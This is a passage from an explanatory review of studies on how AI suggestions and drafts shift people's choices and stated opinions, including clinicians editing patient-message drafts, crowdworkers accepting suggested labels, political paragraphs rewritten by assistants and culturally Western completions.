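*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) used a task that looks more like choosing a smart reply. In the first two of its four experiments, which had 782 participants in all, people saw a stranger's photograph and picked two of six character traits. They did this unaided for 24 faces. For another 24, the software highlighted two traits as an AI's recommendations, though the researchers had chosen them in advance.

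Earlier participants had rated how strongly people associate each trait with men or women. The researchers measured stereotyping as the gap between the average rating of the traits people chose for men and the average rating of those they chose for women. Everyone stereotyped somewhat without recommendations. Recommendations that matched the stereotypes widened the gap, and ones that contradicted them reversed it.

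To compare the two, Allan and colleagues calculated how much of the recommended bias appeared in people's choices:

share passed on = gap in the traits people chose ÷ gap in the traits recommended

In the second experiment, with 191 people, the share was 46% for stereotypical recommendations and 29% for counter-stereotypical ones. Allan and colleagues conclude that advice reinforcing a stereotype spreads more easily than advice challenging it. But the formula includes people's existing stereotyping, which raises the first figure and lowers the second. If people started with a gap of about 8.5% of the recommended one, and both kinds of advice moved them equally, by 37.5%, the shares would be 46% and 29%. So the difference may reflect people's initial stereotyping more than any resistance to counter-stereotypical advice.

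In the third experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote the recommendations as short character descriptions. The shares were then 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Counter-stereotypical advice worked better with a description than as highlighted words alone, but stereotypical advice did not work significantly better. Descriptions based on gender-neutral traits eliminated people's stereotyping, but not in the fourth experiment, where the model's wording was less constrained.

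Stereotypical suggestions clearly changed people's choices here, unlike in Baumler and Daumé's story-writing experiment, probably because people's unaided choices left more room for suggestions to shift them. People also had only a photograph to go on and no reason to care about the answer. Because the recommendations stayed on screen until the end, we can't tell from this experiment whether people would have carried the bias into later unaided choices, as they did with the faces.

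### How a draft anchors the person editing it

Suppose a patient having radiotherapy writes that she has been short of breath since yesterday. Without a draft to work from, her doctor would write, "Please come in today." But the software has drafted a kind and thorough reply that explains some common causes, recommends rest and tells her to book an appointment if she is no better in a week. The doctor thinks a week is too long and changes it to two days.

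The doctor's edited reply is safer than the draft but less safe than the one she would have written without it. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. She edited the draft only until it seemed acceptable. She also over-relied on it, giving it more weight than it deserved. Sending it unchanged because the last fifty drafts had been fine would be more extreme over-reliance.

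In *The effect of using a large language model* (2024), Chen, Guevara and colleagues found signs of anchoring among six radiation oncologists in a simulation at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. GPT-4 produced 100 scenarios in which a cancer patient asked about a symptom, and an oncologist edited them for realism. The six doctors first answered messages as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until acceptable to send. Each doctor handled 26 cases at each stage.

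The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Compared with the doctors' own replies, the drafts less often included instructions to come in, urgently or otherwise, or the doctor's next steps. They more often included an explanation of the symptom and advice on managing it at home. The edited drafts differed significantly in content from the doctors' own replies, but not from the unedited drafts.

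Doctors also agreed with each other more when they edited drafts. Chen and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa (κ), which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement between doctors, corrected for chance, rose from 0.10 to 0.52 when they started from the model's drafts. If two doctors would agree half the time by chance, this means agreement rose from 55% to 76%. Some of the rise is automatic, since people who make few changes to the same text end up with similar texts. But Chen and colleagues think the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment of the patient as well as its wording. The researchers had not told the doctors where the drafts came from, so deference to AI is an unlikely explanation.

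The doctors judged that sending the draft unedited would risk severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments, and death in one, mostly because the draft misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was. Chen and colleagues do not report that any of this dangerous advice survived the editing. The doctors might have kept more of the drafts than they would in practice, because the task was to make each draft acceptable, a lower standard than writing the best reply. Every doctor wrote unaided first, so the order of the tasks could also have affected the results.

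### What doctors do with drafts at work

Doctors seem to be choosier about AI drafts when replying to real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in pilots within hospitals' record systems, few clinicians adopted the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in primary care, in which doctors kept the drafts' pleasantries but made substantive edits. They spent longer reading, saved no time replying and sent longer messages.

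Some of those doctors complained that the drafts focused too much on visits, whereas the drafts in the Boston simulation too rarely included advice to come in. The direction in which a draft influences a decision probably depends on the model and its instructions, so we can't infer from either result which way other medical software would influence decisions.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* includes an example of a doctor editing an AI draft. The 103-word draft said that the patient's elbow might need an X-ray or physical therapy, and that they could decide at the appointment. The doctor kept the friendly opening, "I'm glad to", but sent only 59 words.

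Other clinicians keep much more of the AI's drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that clinicians at a hospital that did not use English chose the draft as a starting point for 58% of messages. When they used more than a tenth of a draft, about 86% of its words ended up in the message. They wrote faster but took longer to read and act, so they saved little time overall.

These figures measure acceptance rather than influence. The Boston simulation is much smaller and less realistic, but it does compare the edited drafts with what the same doctors wrote unaided.

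The newest study suggests that doctors have good reason to make substantive changes to AI drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers compared AI replies with real ones and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply themselves. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". A busy doctor then has to choose between spending time on edits and sending advice she would not have written.

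### Suggested labels

Researchers often pay people to label text, for example by marking whether a comment is hateful, and software can now suggest the labels. A person who accepts a suggested label is making a judgement rather than writing, and researchers draw findings from thousands of these judgements.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, five people read each of 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid vaccination in New York and picked the themes that applied from a list of 20. Some worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's suggestions. The researchers assigned a theme to an excerpt if at least three of the five people chose it.

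Without suggestions, people gave about 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, they gave 81% to 87%, depending on how the software displayed them. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this increase. All five people agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its labels when they worked without suggestions, compared with 38% when the software had already highlighted GPT-4's choices.

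People working alone found 4 excerpts in which residents based their vaccination decisions on data, while people who saw suggestions in text form found 19. A health department reading the second results would think that data mattered to residents nearly five times as often as one reading the first.

The crowdworkers were no faster with suggestions, although they also had to spend time rating how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident and did no worse on questions that checked whether they understood the task. So inattention doesn't seem to explain the result. Many of the excerpts could reasonably take several labels, and a suggested label only has to be plausible for someone to agree with it, much as with the suggested sentences in Bhat and colleagues' interviews.

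Labels from people who have seen a model's suggestions can also make the model look better than it is. Researchers often score a model against human labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the labels of people working alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The second score was higher because the suggestions had moved people's labels closer to GPT-4's.

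Experts might resist AI suggestions more than crowdworkers do. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), annotators at first questioned the model's labels as too general. But Schroeder and colleagues cite the study as showing that analysts who saw the model's list of topics produced a different list from those who hadn't seen it.

### Search suggestions and votes

Search engines also suggest ways to complete what people type, and the psychologist Robert Epstein has long argued that this could affect elections. *Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online?* (Epstein, 2017) describes several experiments on that question, each with 300 Americans. *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)* (Epstein, Mohr and Martinez, 2018) extended the work to voting preferences and concluded that suggestions could shift them dramatically without people noticing.

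Epstein and four colleagues published a longer study in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Volume 160 (2024). According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet, it consisted of five randomised experiments, the last of which simulated an election. The participants were undecided and mostly knew little about the candidates, which should make them easier to influence than real voters, who have usually heard of the candidates and get information from other sources.

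Search suggestions also differ from suggested replies in how they might influence a vote. According to the researchers, a single negative search suggestion can have a large effect because clicking it leads to results that may be strongly biased against the candidate. Most of the persuasion may therefore come from other people's arguments in those results. Tapping a suggested reply such as "Sounds good!" leads to nothing further to read. Epstein's work is therefore better evidence that suggestions can direct people's attention than that accepting suggested words changes a vote.

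### Telling good influence from bad

A suggestion that changes a decision may improve it. If a draft reminds a doctor to ask about a drug she had forgotten, she should follow it. We can't tell from most of the studies above how often suggestions improve decisions. Schroeder and colleagues had no correct labels for comparison, and judgments of a stranger's character from a photograph can't be checked because nobody knows the stranger's true character.

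Suppose three doctors read the same messages and decide whether each patient needs to be seen that day. Without help, each is right 70% of the time. One always follows the AI draft, one weighs it up and one ignores it. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Doctor | Right when the draft is correct | Right when the draft is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows it | 100% | 0% |
| Weighs it up | 90% | 65% |
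| Ignores it | 70% | 70% |

A study that used only correct drafts would make the first doctor look best, and one that used only wrong drafts would favour the third. Researchers who use both can work out how each would do in practice:

overall accuracy = a × accuracy with correct drafts + (1 − a) × accuracy with wrong drafts

If 80% of the drafts are correct, a doctor who weighs them up is right 85% of the time, compared with 80% for one who always follows them. If 90% are correct, the doctor who weighs them up is right 87.5% of the time, and the one who always follows them does better, at 90%. So frequent acceptance is not in itself over-reliance. The type of error also matters, since telling someone with a blood clot to wait a week is much worse than calling in someone with a cold.

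In their second experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, and paired them in turn with three algorithms. One was always correct, one guessed about 25 points too high on average, and one was erratic but not biased. People gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they could not copy it.

With the accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased one, their estimates went from an average of 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high, but their average error did not get measurably worse. Measuring only the size of people's errors would therefore have missed the harm. Participants also thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had influenced them about equally. This makes asking people which advice influenced them a poor way to separate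 good influence from bad.

Medical AI can influence clinicians' decisions for the better. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), some clinicians received alerts from a tool called AI Consult. In visits that triggered more alerts, they took time to respond and made fewer treatment errors than clinicians without the tool. The alerts gave advice on treatment rather than suggested replies, and an AI model, GPT-4.1, identified the errors. An alert can arrive after the clinician has made her own decision, so it is less likely than a draft to anchor her.

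People can also filter out some bad suggestions. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an AI checker and found 0.27 errors per draft among the drafts clinicians used, compared with 0.69 among those they didn't. Clinicians may have corrected some of the remaining errors before sending. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical appointments, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

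According to both sources, omissions are harder to catch than incorrect statements. A doctor can cross out a wrong dose when she sees it, but if a draft fails to ask about chest pain, she has to think of chest pain herself. A study of suggested replies should therefore include some drafts that are wrong only because they leave something out.

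## What ordinary assistants do to stated opinions

The writing experiments that found a change in beliefs used deliberately biased assistants. Most people write with ordinary assistants, meaning widely available models that nobody has told to favour a side. Two studies from 2026 found that these also change the opinions people express, but in one, writers who used AI seemed more extreme, while in the other, more of them took no side.

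### How readers see people who write with AI

Röttger and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults for their opinions on three political propositions each, drawn at random from a list of 100 on subjects such as immigration and climate policy. For each proposition, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph using only one of these three inputs. Participants edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then chose which of the two paragraphs they would use to explain their view to someone.

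Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and a typical edit left about 96% of the text unchanged. They preferred the AI's version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, even though choosing the AI's no longer saved them any work.

Another 10,017 people each rated ten paragraphs on 29 questions about the writing and the writer. The researchers didn't tell them that AI might have written some of the paragraphs. The main comparison left out cases where writers preferred their own paragraph to the AI's, since they would be unlikely to send the AI's, but including these cases did not change the conclusions.

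On scales from 0 to 100, AI made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions and 7.8 points more confident. They also seemed 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry. The largest change was in informativeness, with readers rating the paragraph 23.4 points higher. Readers also guessed that the writers were richer and better educated. The odds of placing a writer in a higher education bracket were 5.3 times as high with AI, so if readers thought half of the writers had degrees without AI, they would think about 84% did with it.

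People who wrote hesitantly changed most. Writers whose own paragraphs were rated near the bottom for confidence gained 18.3 points, while those rated near the top gained 2.6. Some of that difference is probably chance, because only about ten readers rated each paragraph, and a writer whose first score was low by bad luck would tend to score higher the second time anyway. But AI-assisted writers also resembled each other more on most of the 29 questions.

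The less the writer gave the model, the more the model changed how she came across. Across the 20 questions with a 100-point scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the model received only a rating and 10.2 when it received a list of reasons. The average was 6.0 when the researchers asked the model to improve a finished paragraph and 4.8 when they asked it to rewrite one. Compared with their own paragraphs, writers seemed most extreme when the model worked from their reasons.

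Röttger and colleagues tested whether the AI paragraphs represented the writers more accurately than the writers' own paragraphs did. They compared readers' impressions with what the writers had reported about themselves on the same questions, and found that the impressions were less accurate on average with AI. This doesn't rule out that AI helped some writers say what they meant. Many people struggle to put a firm opinion into words, and many of these writers felt that the AI had done it better.

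### The changes writers minded

The researchers also asked writers to rate how they would feel about AI changing the way they came across, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 100 (completely fine with it). Writers rated seeming clearer at 80.8, seeming more informative at 72.5, and seeming more politically extreme at 35.0. In general, they welcomed changes to the quality of their writing and disliked changes to their apparent opinions, emotions or background.

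According to these answers, people wanted most of the largest changes. But the same paragraphs contained both wanted and unwanted changes, and writers approved them with few edits. They may not have noticed that they sounded more extreme, or they may have decided that the clarity was worth it. Warning a new group of writers about the unwanted changes made no reliable difference to how often they edited the text or preferred it, which suggests that ignorance of these changes isn't the main reason writers approve the text.

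A third possibility is that people don't think of extremity as separate from clarity and confidence. Readers who found a writer more extreme also tended to find her clearer and more confident (correlations of 0.52 and 0.60). Deleting "I suppose" and "in some cases" from a paragraph about immigration makes it clearer, but also makes the writer sound more certain.

### Trust and persuasion

Sounding better educated or more certain matters more if readers act on that impression. In Röttger and colleagues' Trust Game, each reader saw four paragraphs, two written by people alone and two written with AI. She had 20p to divide between herself and each writer. The writer would supposedly receive three times what she gave and could return some of it.

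Readers gave AI-assisted authors 1.56p more on average. The researchers had picked paragraphs where AI had changed readers' impressions either very little or a great deal. Authors received 0.58p more with AI where the change had been small and 2.49p more where it had been large.

The writers weren't playing the game themselves, and every reader got back one and a half times what she had given, whoever had written the paragraphs. The experiment therefore shows that readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, but not whether those writers deserved the extra trust.

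In a separate experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's side than paragraphs people had written alone. The advantage was 2.87 points where AI had changed impressions a lot, but there was no measurable advantage where it had changed them very little.

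Röttger and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the distortion itself increases trust and persuasion. The pattern is suggestive, but they sorted existing paragraphs by how much AI had changed them and did not assign the amount of change at random. AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, and a weak paragraph is easy to improve on. Their measure of distortion also included clarity and informativeness, so some of what persuaded readers may have been better writing, which few people would ordinarily call distortion.

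### More essays that took no side

The other study suggests a different conclusion. In *How LLMs [large language models] Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to use however they liked. A larger model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it doesn't, or neutral.

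The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the AI than among people who wrote without it. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the essays written without AI had been neutral, for example, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been. It doesn't mean that AI turned 70% of essays neutral, although the paper's introduction could give that impression.

The researchers randomly assigned access to the AI, but people chose how heavily to use it. Of the 55 with access, they classed 28 as light users, who had written most of the essay themselves and used the AI for tasks such as getting information or feedback. The headline figure compares the other 27 with the control group. People with no strong view on money and happiness may be more inclined to let a model write the essay, and they might have written a neutral one without it.

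Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 in the control group, who had none, would avoid this problem. If light users were neutral as often as the control group, the increase across everyone with access would be 34%, about half the headline figure. If undecided people were simply more likely to become heavy users, light users would be neutral less often than the control group, and the overall increase would be close to zero.

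Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavy users' essays failed to convey their actual opinions. That may be right, but their questionnaires covered attitudes to AI and to writing and didn't include a direct question about money and happiness. Heavy users reported afterwards that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with the result as people who had written alone. Their essays also contained about half as many pronouns, less personal experience and more statistics. The complaints about voice and creativity don't contradict the writers in the British study who said AI had captured their opinion better, because a person can agree with every sentence of an essay that doesn't sound like her.

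### Asking only for grammar

People might avoid these effects by writing the text themselves and using AI only to correct it. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to three models, with instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding the argument.

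To compare the results, Abdulhai and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The students' revisions made small changes in many directions. The models' revisions mostly made larger changes, all in roughly the same direction. According to the researchers, the models' revisions moved the essays towards supporting self-driving cars.

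One student wrote that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked for grammar edits, Claude changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, which made a clear argument contradictory.

But the finding about grammar is weaker than it sounds, because the models had also received the expert's comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A request to fix the grammar conflicts with a comment that the argument needs more evidence. Without the comments, grammar edits changed the meaning much less. On one of the researchers' measures, the average shift fell from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini.

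The "minimal" edits in the study were not really minimal, because the instruction was to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length, and a user who asks for that should expect more than small corrections. The results are a good reason to reread a corrected text, particularly its conclusions, but they don't show that an ordinary grammar check usually changes what someone is arguing.

### Scores in peer review

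Researchers who review papers for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, give their opinions in written reviews and scores. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran his company's detection software on the reviews for the 2026 conference and classed 15,899 of them as fully written by AI. Abdulhai and colleagues say these reviewers were forbidden to use AI, but ICLR allowed it if reviewers disclosed it and took responsibility for the result.

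Abdulhai and colleagues picked about 9,000 papers that each had one review written by a person and one written by AI. The average scores they report are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but their abstract describes the AI-written reviews' scores as a full point higher.

The human and AI-written reviews also criticised different things. About 14% of the human reviews listed lack of clarity among a paper's main weaknesses, compared with about 6% of the AI-written ones. The AI-written reviews more often raised reproducibility and whether a method would work at a larger scale.

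Emi argues that the higher scores show reviewers letting AI judge papers for them. If they had used AI only to word their own opinions, he reasons, the average scores would be the same. But reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may already have been more lenient. For example, a reviewer who has barely read a paper has good reasons both to let AI write the review and to avoid a harsh score.

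Evidence from earlier years suggests that reviewers kept much of their own judgement. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) compared AI-assisted and unassisted reviews of the same papers at the 2024 and 2025 conferences. The AI-assisted scores were 0.24 points higher for papers written without AI and 0.34 higher for papers written with it. The difference was mainly on weak papers. The researchers then had GPT-4o review a sample of the 2025 papers by itself. It gave nearly everything a 6 or a 7, and its scores were 1.6 points higher than people's for papers written without AI and 2.2 higher for papers written with it.

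The scores of reviewers who used AI differed from their colleagues' scores by only about 15% as much as the model's own scores did. Some reviewers may have lowered the model's suggested score, and others may have picked a score first and asked the model to justify it, but Sharma and colleagues could not observe which. The 2026 average of 4.43 is also well below what GPT-4o would have given, although reviewers may have used newer and harsher models by then.

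### Why one study found extremes and the other neutrality

The British and American studies differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Röttger and colleagues | Abdulhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model received | The writer's rating, reasons or paragraph | Whatever the writer chose to type |
| Subject | 100 political propositions | Whether money leads to happiness |
| What the researchers measured | How extreme people found the writer | How many essays GPT-4o judged neutral |
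| Who used the AI text | Everyone received an AI paragraph | 27 of 55 people, who chose to rely on it |
| Comparison | The same writer's own paragraph | Essays by other people |

The first row probably matters most. In the British study, the model always had some information about the writer's opinion. In the American study, a participant could ask for an essay on money and happiness without giving her opinion, and the essay's position then had to come from the model.

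In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model is given the stance. They told nine models to argue for an assigned stance on each of 112 debate topics in up to 100 words. Each model then read its own argument, without the instruction, and judged the argument's stance. The table shows how often that judgement matched the assigned stance for the model used in the American study and for a much newer one.

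| Stance the model had to argue | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 93% | 99.6% |
| Agree | 11% | 15% |
| Neutral | 72% | 70% |
| Disagree | 31% | 14% |
| Disagree strongly | 78% | 98% |

The models left most strong opinions unchanged but strengthened most mild ones. Based on the published averages, GPT-4o-mini turned about 60% of mild stances into strong ones on the same side, and GPT-5.4 turned about 80%. GPT-4o-mini made only about 1% of non-neutral stances neutral, and GPT-5.4 made almost none neutral. So a general tendency to weaken the opinions a model is given is unlikely to explain the neutral essays in the American study.

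These figures exaggerate how extreme the arguments would seem to people. When nine human readers judged 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on whether to abandon AI, most of them recognised as mild the disagreement that the model itself had rated as strong. To the readers, all 20 arguments meant to mildly support abandoning AI came across as opposing it. This was only one topic, and a model might be expected to behave unusually on it, but Liu and colleagues found reversals on other topics too.

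Models behave differently when users don't give them a stance. *IssueBench (2025)*, led by Röttger, found that GPT-4o-mini rarely took a side when asked to write about the ethics of abortion but tended to be positive about environmental policies. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance (2026)* tested six models on 107 issues in the Swedish election. Given an issue but no stance, GPT wrote mostly neutral or ambivalent text on 77 of them. Grok wrote mostly in favour of the proposition on 50, and DeepSeek did so on 38. A Grok user might therefore get a one-sided essay on an issue where a GPT user would get a balanced one.

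A resident might be mildly against closing Mill Street to cars because she worries about the bakery. If she tells her assistant this and asks for a letter to the council, it may write a forceful objection. If she just asks for a letter about the closure, it may write a thoughtful account of both sides. The council wouldn't learn from either letter that she is mildly against the closure.

This explanation fits both studies, but nobody has tested it directly. One transcript from Abdulhai and colleagues is consistent with it. A light user asked GPT-4o-mini how money leads to happiness, and its answer began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted". The writer used some of its arguments but still wrote an essay saying that money can certainly lead to happiness. Someone who had pasted in the answer would have had a neutral essay. The choice to rely on AI could also explain the neutral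 essays on its own, and with only 27 heavy users, it is hard to separate that from the effect of the model's habits.

A direct test would have people write about the same question with the same model, and randomly assign whether the model sees their opinion first. If the explanation is right, the texts would become more extreme when the model sees the opinion and more neutral when it doesn't. If the texts became more neutral in both groups, the subject or the way of measuring neutrality would be a better explanation.

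### Whether the writer's own opinion moves

None of this shows that ordinary assistants change what writers believe. Röttger and colleagues recorded each writer's agreement before showing the AI's paragraph but report no second rating after it. Abdulhai and colleagues examined only the opinions expressed in the essays. *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) is a pilot that randomly assigned how much AI help people got, but it had only 24 students and measured the quality and ownership of their essays, not their opinions.

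Biased scanning implies that opinions shift because one side's arguments come to mind more easily. If so, a writer who reads a confident paragraph in favour of her own view should then hold that view a little more strongly, while someone who reads a balanced essay might become less sure. When a writer approves a paragraph that sounds more extreme than her own and says it reflects her opinion better, her opinion may already have begun to shift, or she may have held the stronger view all along and toned it down when writing for strangers.

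But there are also reasons to expect smaller shifts in opinion than in the experiments with biased assistants. An ordinary assistant that follows the writer's lead mostly gives her arguments for what she already thinks, and she may know many of them. In the British study, writers had also just listed their own reasons and written their own paragraphs, which may have settled their opinions before they saw the AI's version.

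A biased assistant shifts a group's average opinion because it pushes everyone the same way. An ordinary assistant that strengthens whatever people already think would make supporters of a policy more supportive and opponents more opposed, leaving the average unchanged. An experiment that compares only averages could easily miss this effect. To detect it, researchers would have to ask each person's opinion before and after they use the assistant, and check whether people had moved further from the middle.

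## Whose values the suggestions carry

Nobody has told an ordinary assistant to take a side, but it still needs a default for what to suggest when the writer hasn't said what she wants. That default comes partly from the text the model learned from, and partly from the people who rated its answers, the company that made it and the business that built it into a product. The writer can usually influence the suggestions only after all of these have shaped them.

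### An investor called "him"

In January 2018, a Google scientist wrote about meeting an investor. Smart Compose, Gmail's inline completion feature, suggested "do you want to meet him" as the next sentence, according to Engadget's *Google pulls gender pronouns from Gmail Smart Compose to reduce bias* (2018). The model had learned to assume that investors are men from what people write, not from a decision by anyone at Google. People who write about investors presumably say "him" more often than "her".

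Ranking then exaggerates the pattern, as it does with friendly replies. Even if 30% of emails about an investor used "her", software that shows only the most probable completion would suggest "him" every time.

Google responded by barring Smart Compose from suggesting gendered pronouns. After "I love", Gmail might propose "you" or "it", but not "him" or "her", according to Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*. Government Technology's *Question of the Day* (2018) reports that the team had tried to keep the pronouns, but none of its solutions fully removed the risk of bias. The ban affected less than 1% of suggestions.

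According to Mashable's *Google got rid of Smart Compose pronouns because humans are sexist*, Google said the rule had been in place since the feature launched in May 2018. The company discussed it publicly only in November, so for six months users had no easy way to know about it. The rule also depended on someone noticing the problem.

### The taste of paid raters

The people paid to compare a model's answers during training also influence its defaults. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in the words that models overuse. They had two versions of Meta's Llama model, only one of which had been trained on such comparisons, continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The version with this training used the verb "underscore" about 29 times as often.

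The researchers then asked 400 people to choose between pairs of abstracts similar in length and content, except that one contained more words characteristic of the trained model. They excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. The rest chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

Training can turn such a slight preference into a larger one. If one text wins a share p of comparisons with another, and β is again the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, then in the idealised case training multiplies the first text's odds against the second by:

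(p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/β)

With p at 0.524 and β at its common setting of 0.1, this comes to about 2.6. That is a large increase to result from a preference few raters would notice, but it is far less than 29. Either the raters who trained Llama had stronger preferences than these participants, or other parts of the training also contributed.

Because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South, Juzek and Ward recruited participants there, 90% of them from Africa. They point out that raters and users may expect different things from a text. A resident using AI to write to an English council may be offered wording that a rater in Nairobi preferred, without either of them knowing.

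### One hidden instruction

A business that builds a model into its own software can add instructions that users never see. In *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication*, Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2023) asked people to email their manager requesting a promotion. GPT-4 had hidden instructions to continue the email in a self-assured manner for some participants and in a hesitant manner for others. A third group wrote without AI. An employer could add similar instructions to the assistant in its staff's email.

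In a study of 738 participants, about two-thirds of those with an assistant agreed that it "was made for people like me". Neither the style of the suggestions nor the participant's gender made a significant difference, although the researchers had thought that self-assured suggestions might make women and non-binary people feel that the tool was made for someone else.

The style did affect how much control people felt they had. Of the people given hesitant suggestions, 61% reported a lot or a great deal of control over the writing process, compared with just under half of those given self-assured ones. Kadoma and colleagues also found that style affected people's sense that the message was their own. The self-assured assistant wrote 55% of the average email and the hesitant one 45%, so people with the self-assured assistant may have felt less in control partly because they let it write more.

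People who felt more included also felt more in control, particularly women and non-binary participants. But the researchers did not randomly assign feelings of inclusion, and they think people probably already had these feelings before the experiment.

### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

Suggestions can carry cultural defaults without any such instruction. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned some participants in each country to receive inline completions from GPT-4o.

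GPT-4o's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. In a preliminary check, adding "Give American suggestions" to the instructions made little difference, because the model already tended to make American suggestions. But when the text already mentioned something Indian, the suggestions became Indian too. The model's training had evidently covered Diwali, so the problem was mainly in what it ranked first. USC Dornsife reports that researchers there want developers to put more real-world diversity into training text. That may help, but a model trained on plenty of text about Diwali can still suggest Christmas to everyone.

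The table compares people writing with and without suggestions.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per task, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Similarity between Indian and American texts (1 = identical) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a computer identified the writer's country | 90.6% | 83.5% |
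| The same, for the email only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The evidence is weak for Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that Americans gained more efficiency from the suggestions. Indians saved at least as much time. The researchers found a smaller gain for Indians only when they divided each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted. Indians accepted more suggestions, which automatically lowers that figure. If two people both write 0.4 words per second, and one accepts four suggestions and the other five, the second scores 20% lower without having gained less.

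The evidence that Indians' and Americans' writing became more alike is better, because the researchers assigned the suggestions at random. Writing also became more alike within each country, so some of the change came from everyone moving towards the same model's style. To find out which group had moved towards the other, the researchers compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who didn't, and then the reverse. Suggestions brought Indian texts closer to unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts closer to unaided Indian ones by 0.12. The difference supports a shift towards American style, but it is small for a study of 118 people.

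The participants' texts show how cultural detail can go missing when people write with suggestions. An Indian participant writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, and worshipping cows. Another, who had suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but also called it "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations", a description that would fit Christmas equally well. One writer described Malabar-style biryani made with nutmeg and served with lemon pickle and date chutney, while a text written with suggestions described biryani's "rich flavors and spices".

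The researchers picked these examples, and different people wrote them, so they illustrate the change but don't measure it well. There is less evidence that people changed their answers. Sushi was the favourite food in three essays by Indians with suggestions and in none by Indians writing alone. Christmas was the favourite holiday of 3 out of 24 Indians without suggestions and 5 out of 36 with them, nearly the same share.

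### More alike in style

Homogenisation, a fall in the variety of texts or views across many writers, can also happen when writers have finished a text and only want it polished. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts and was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026.

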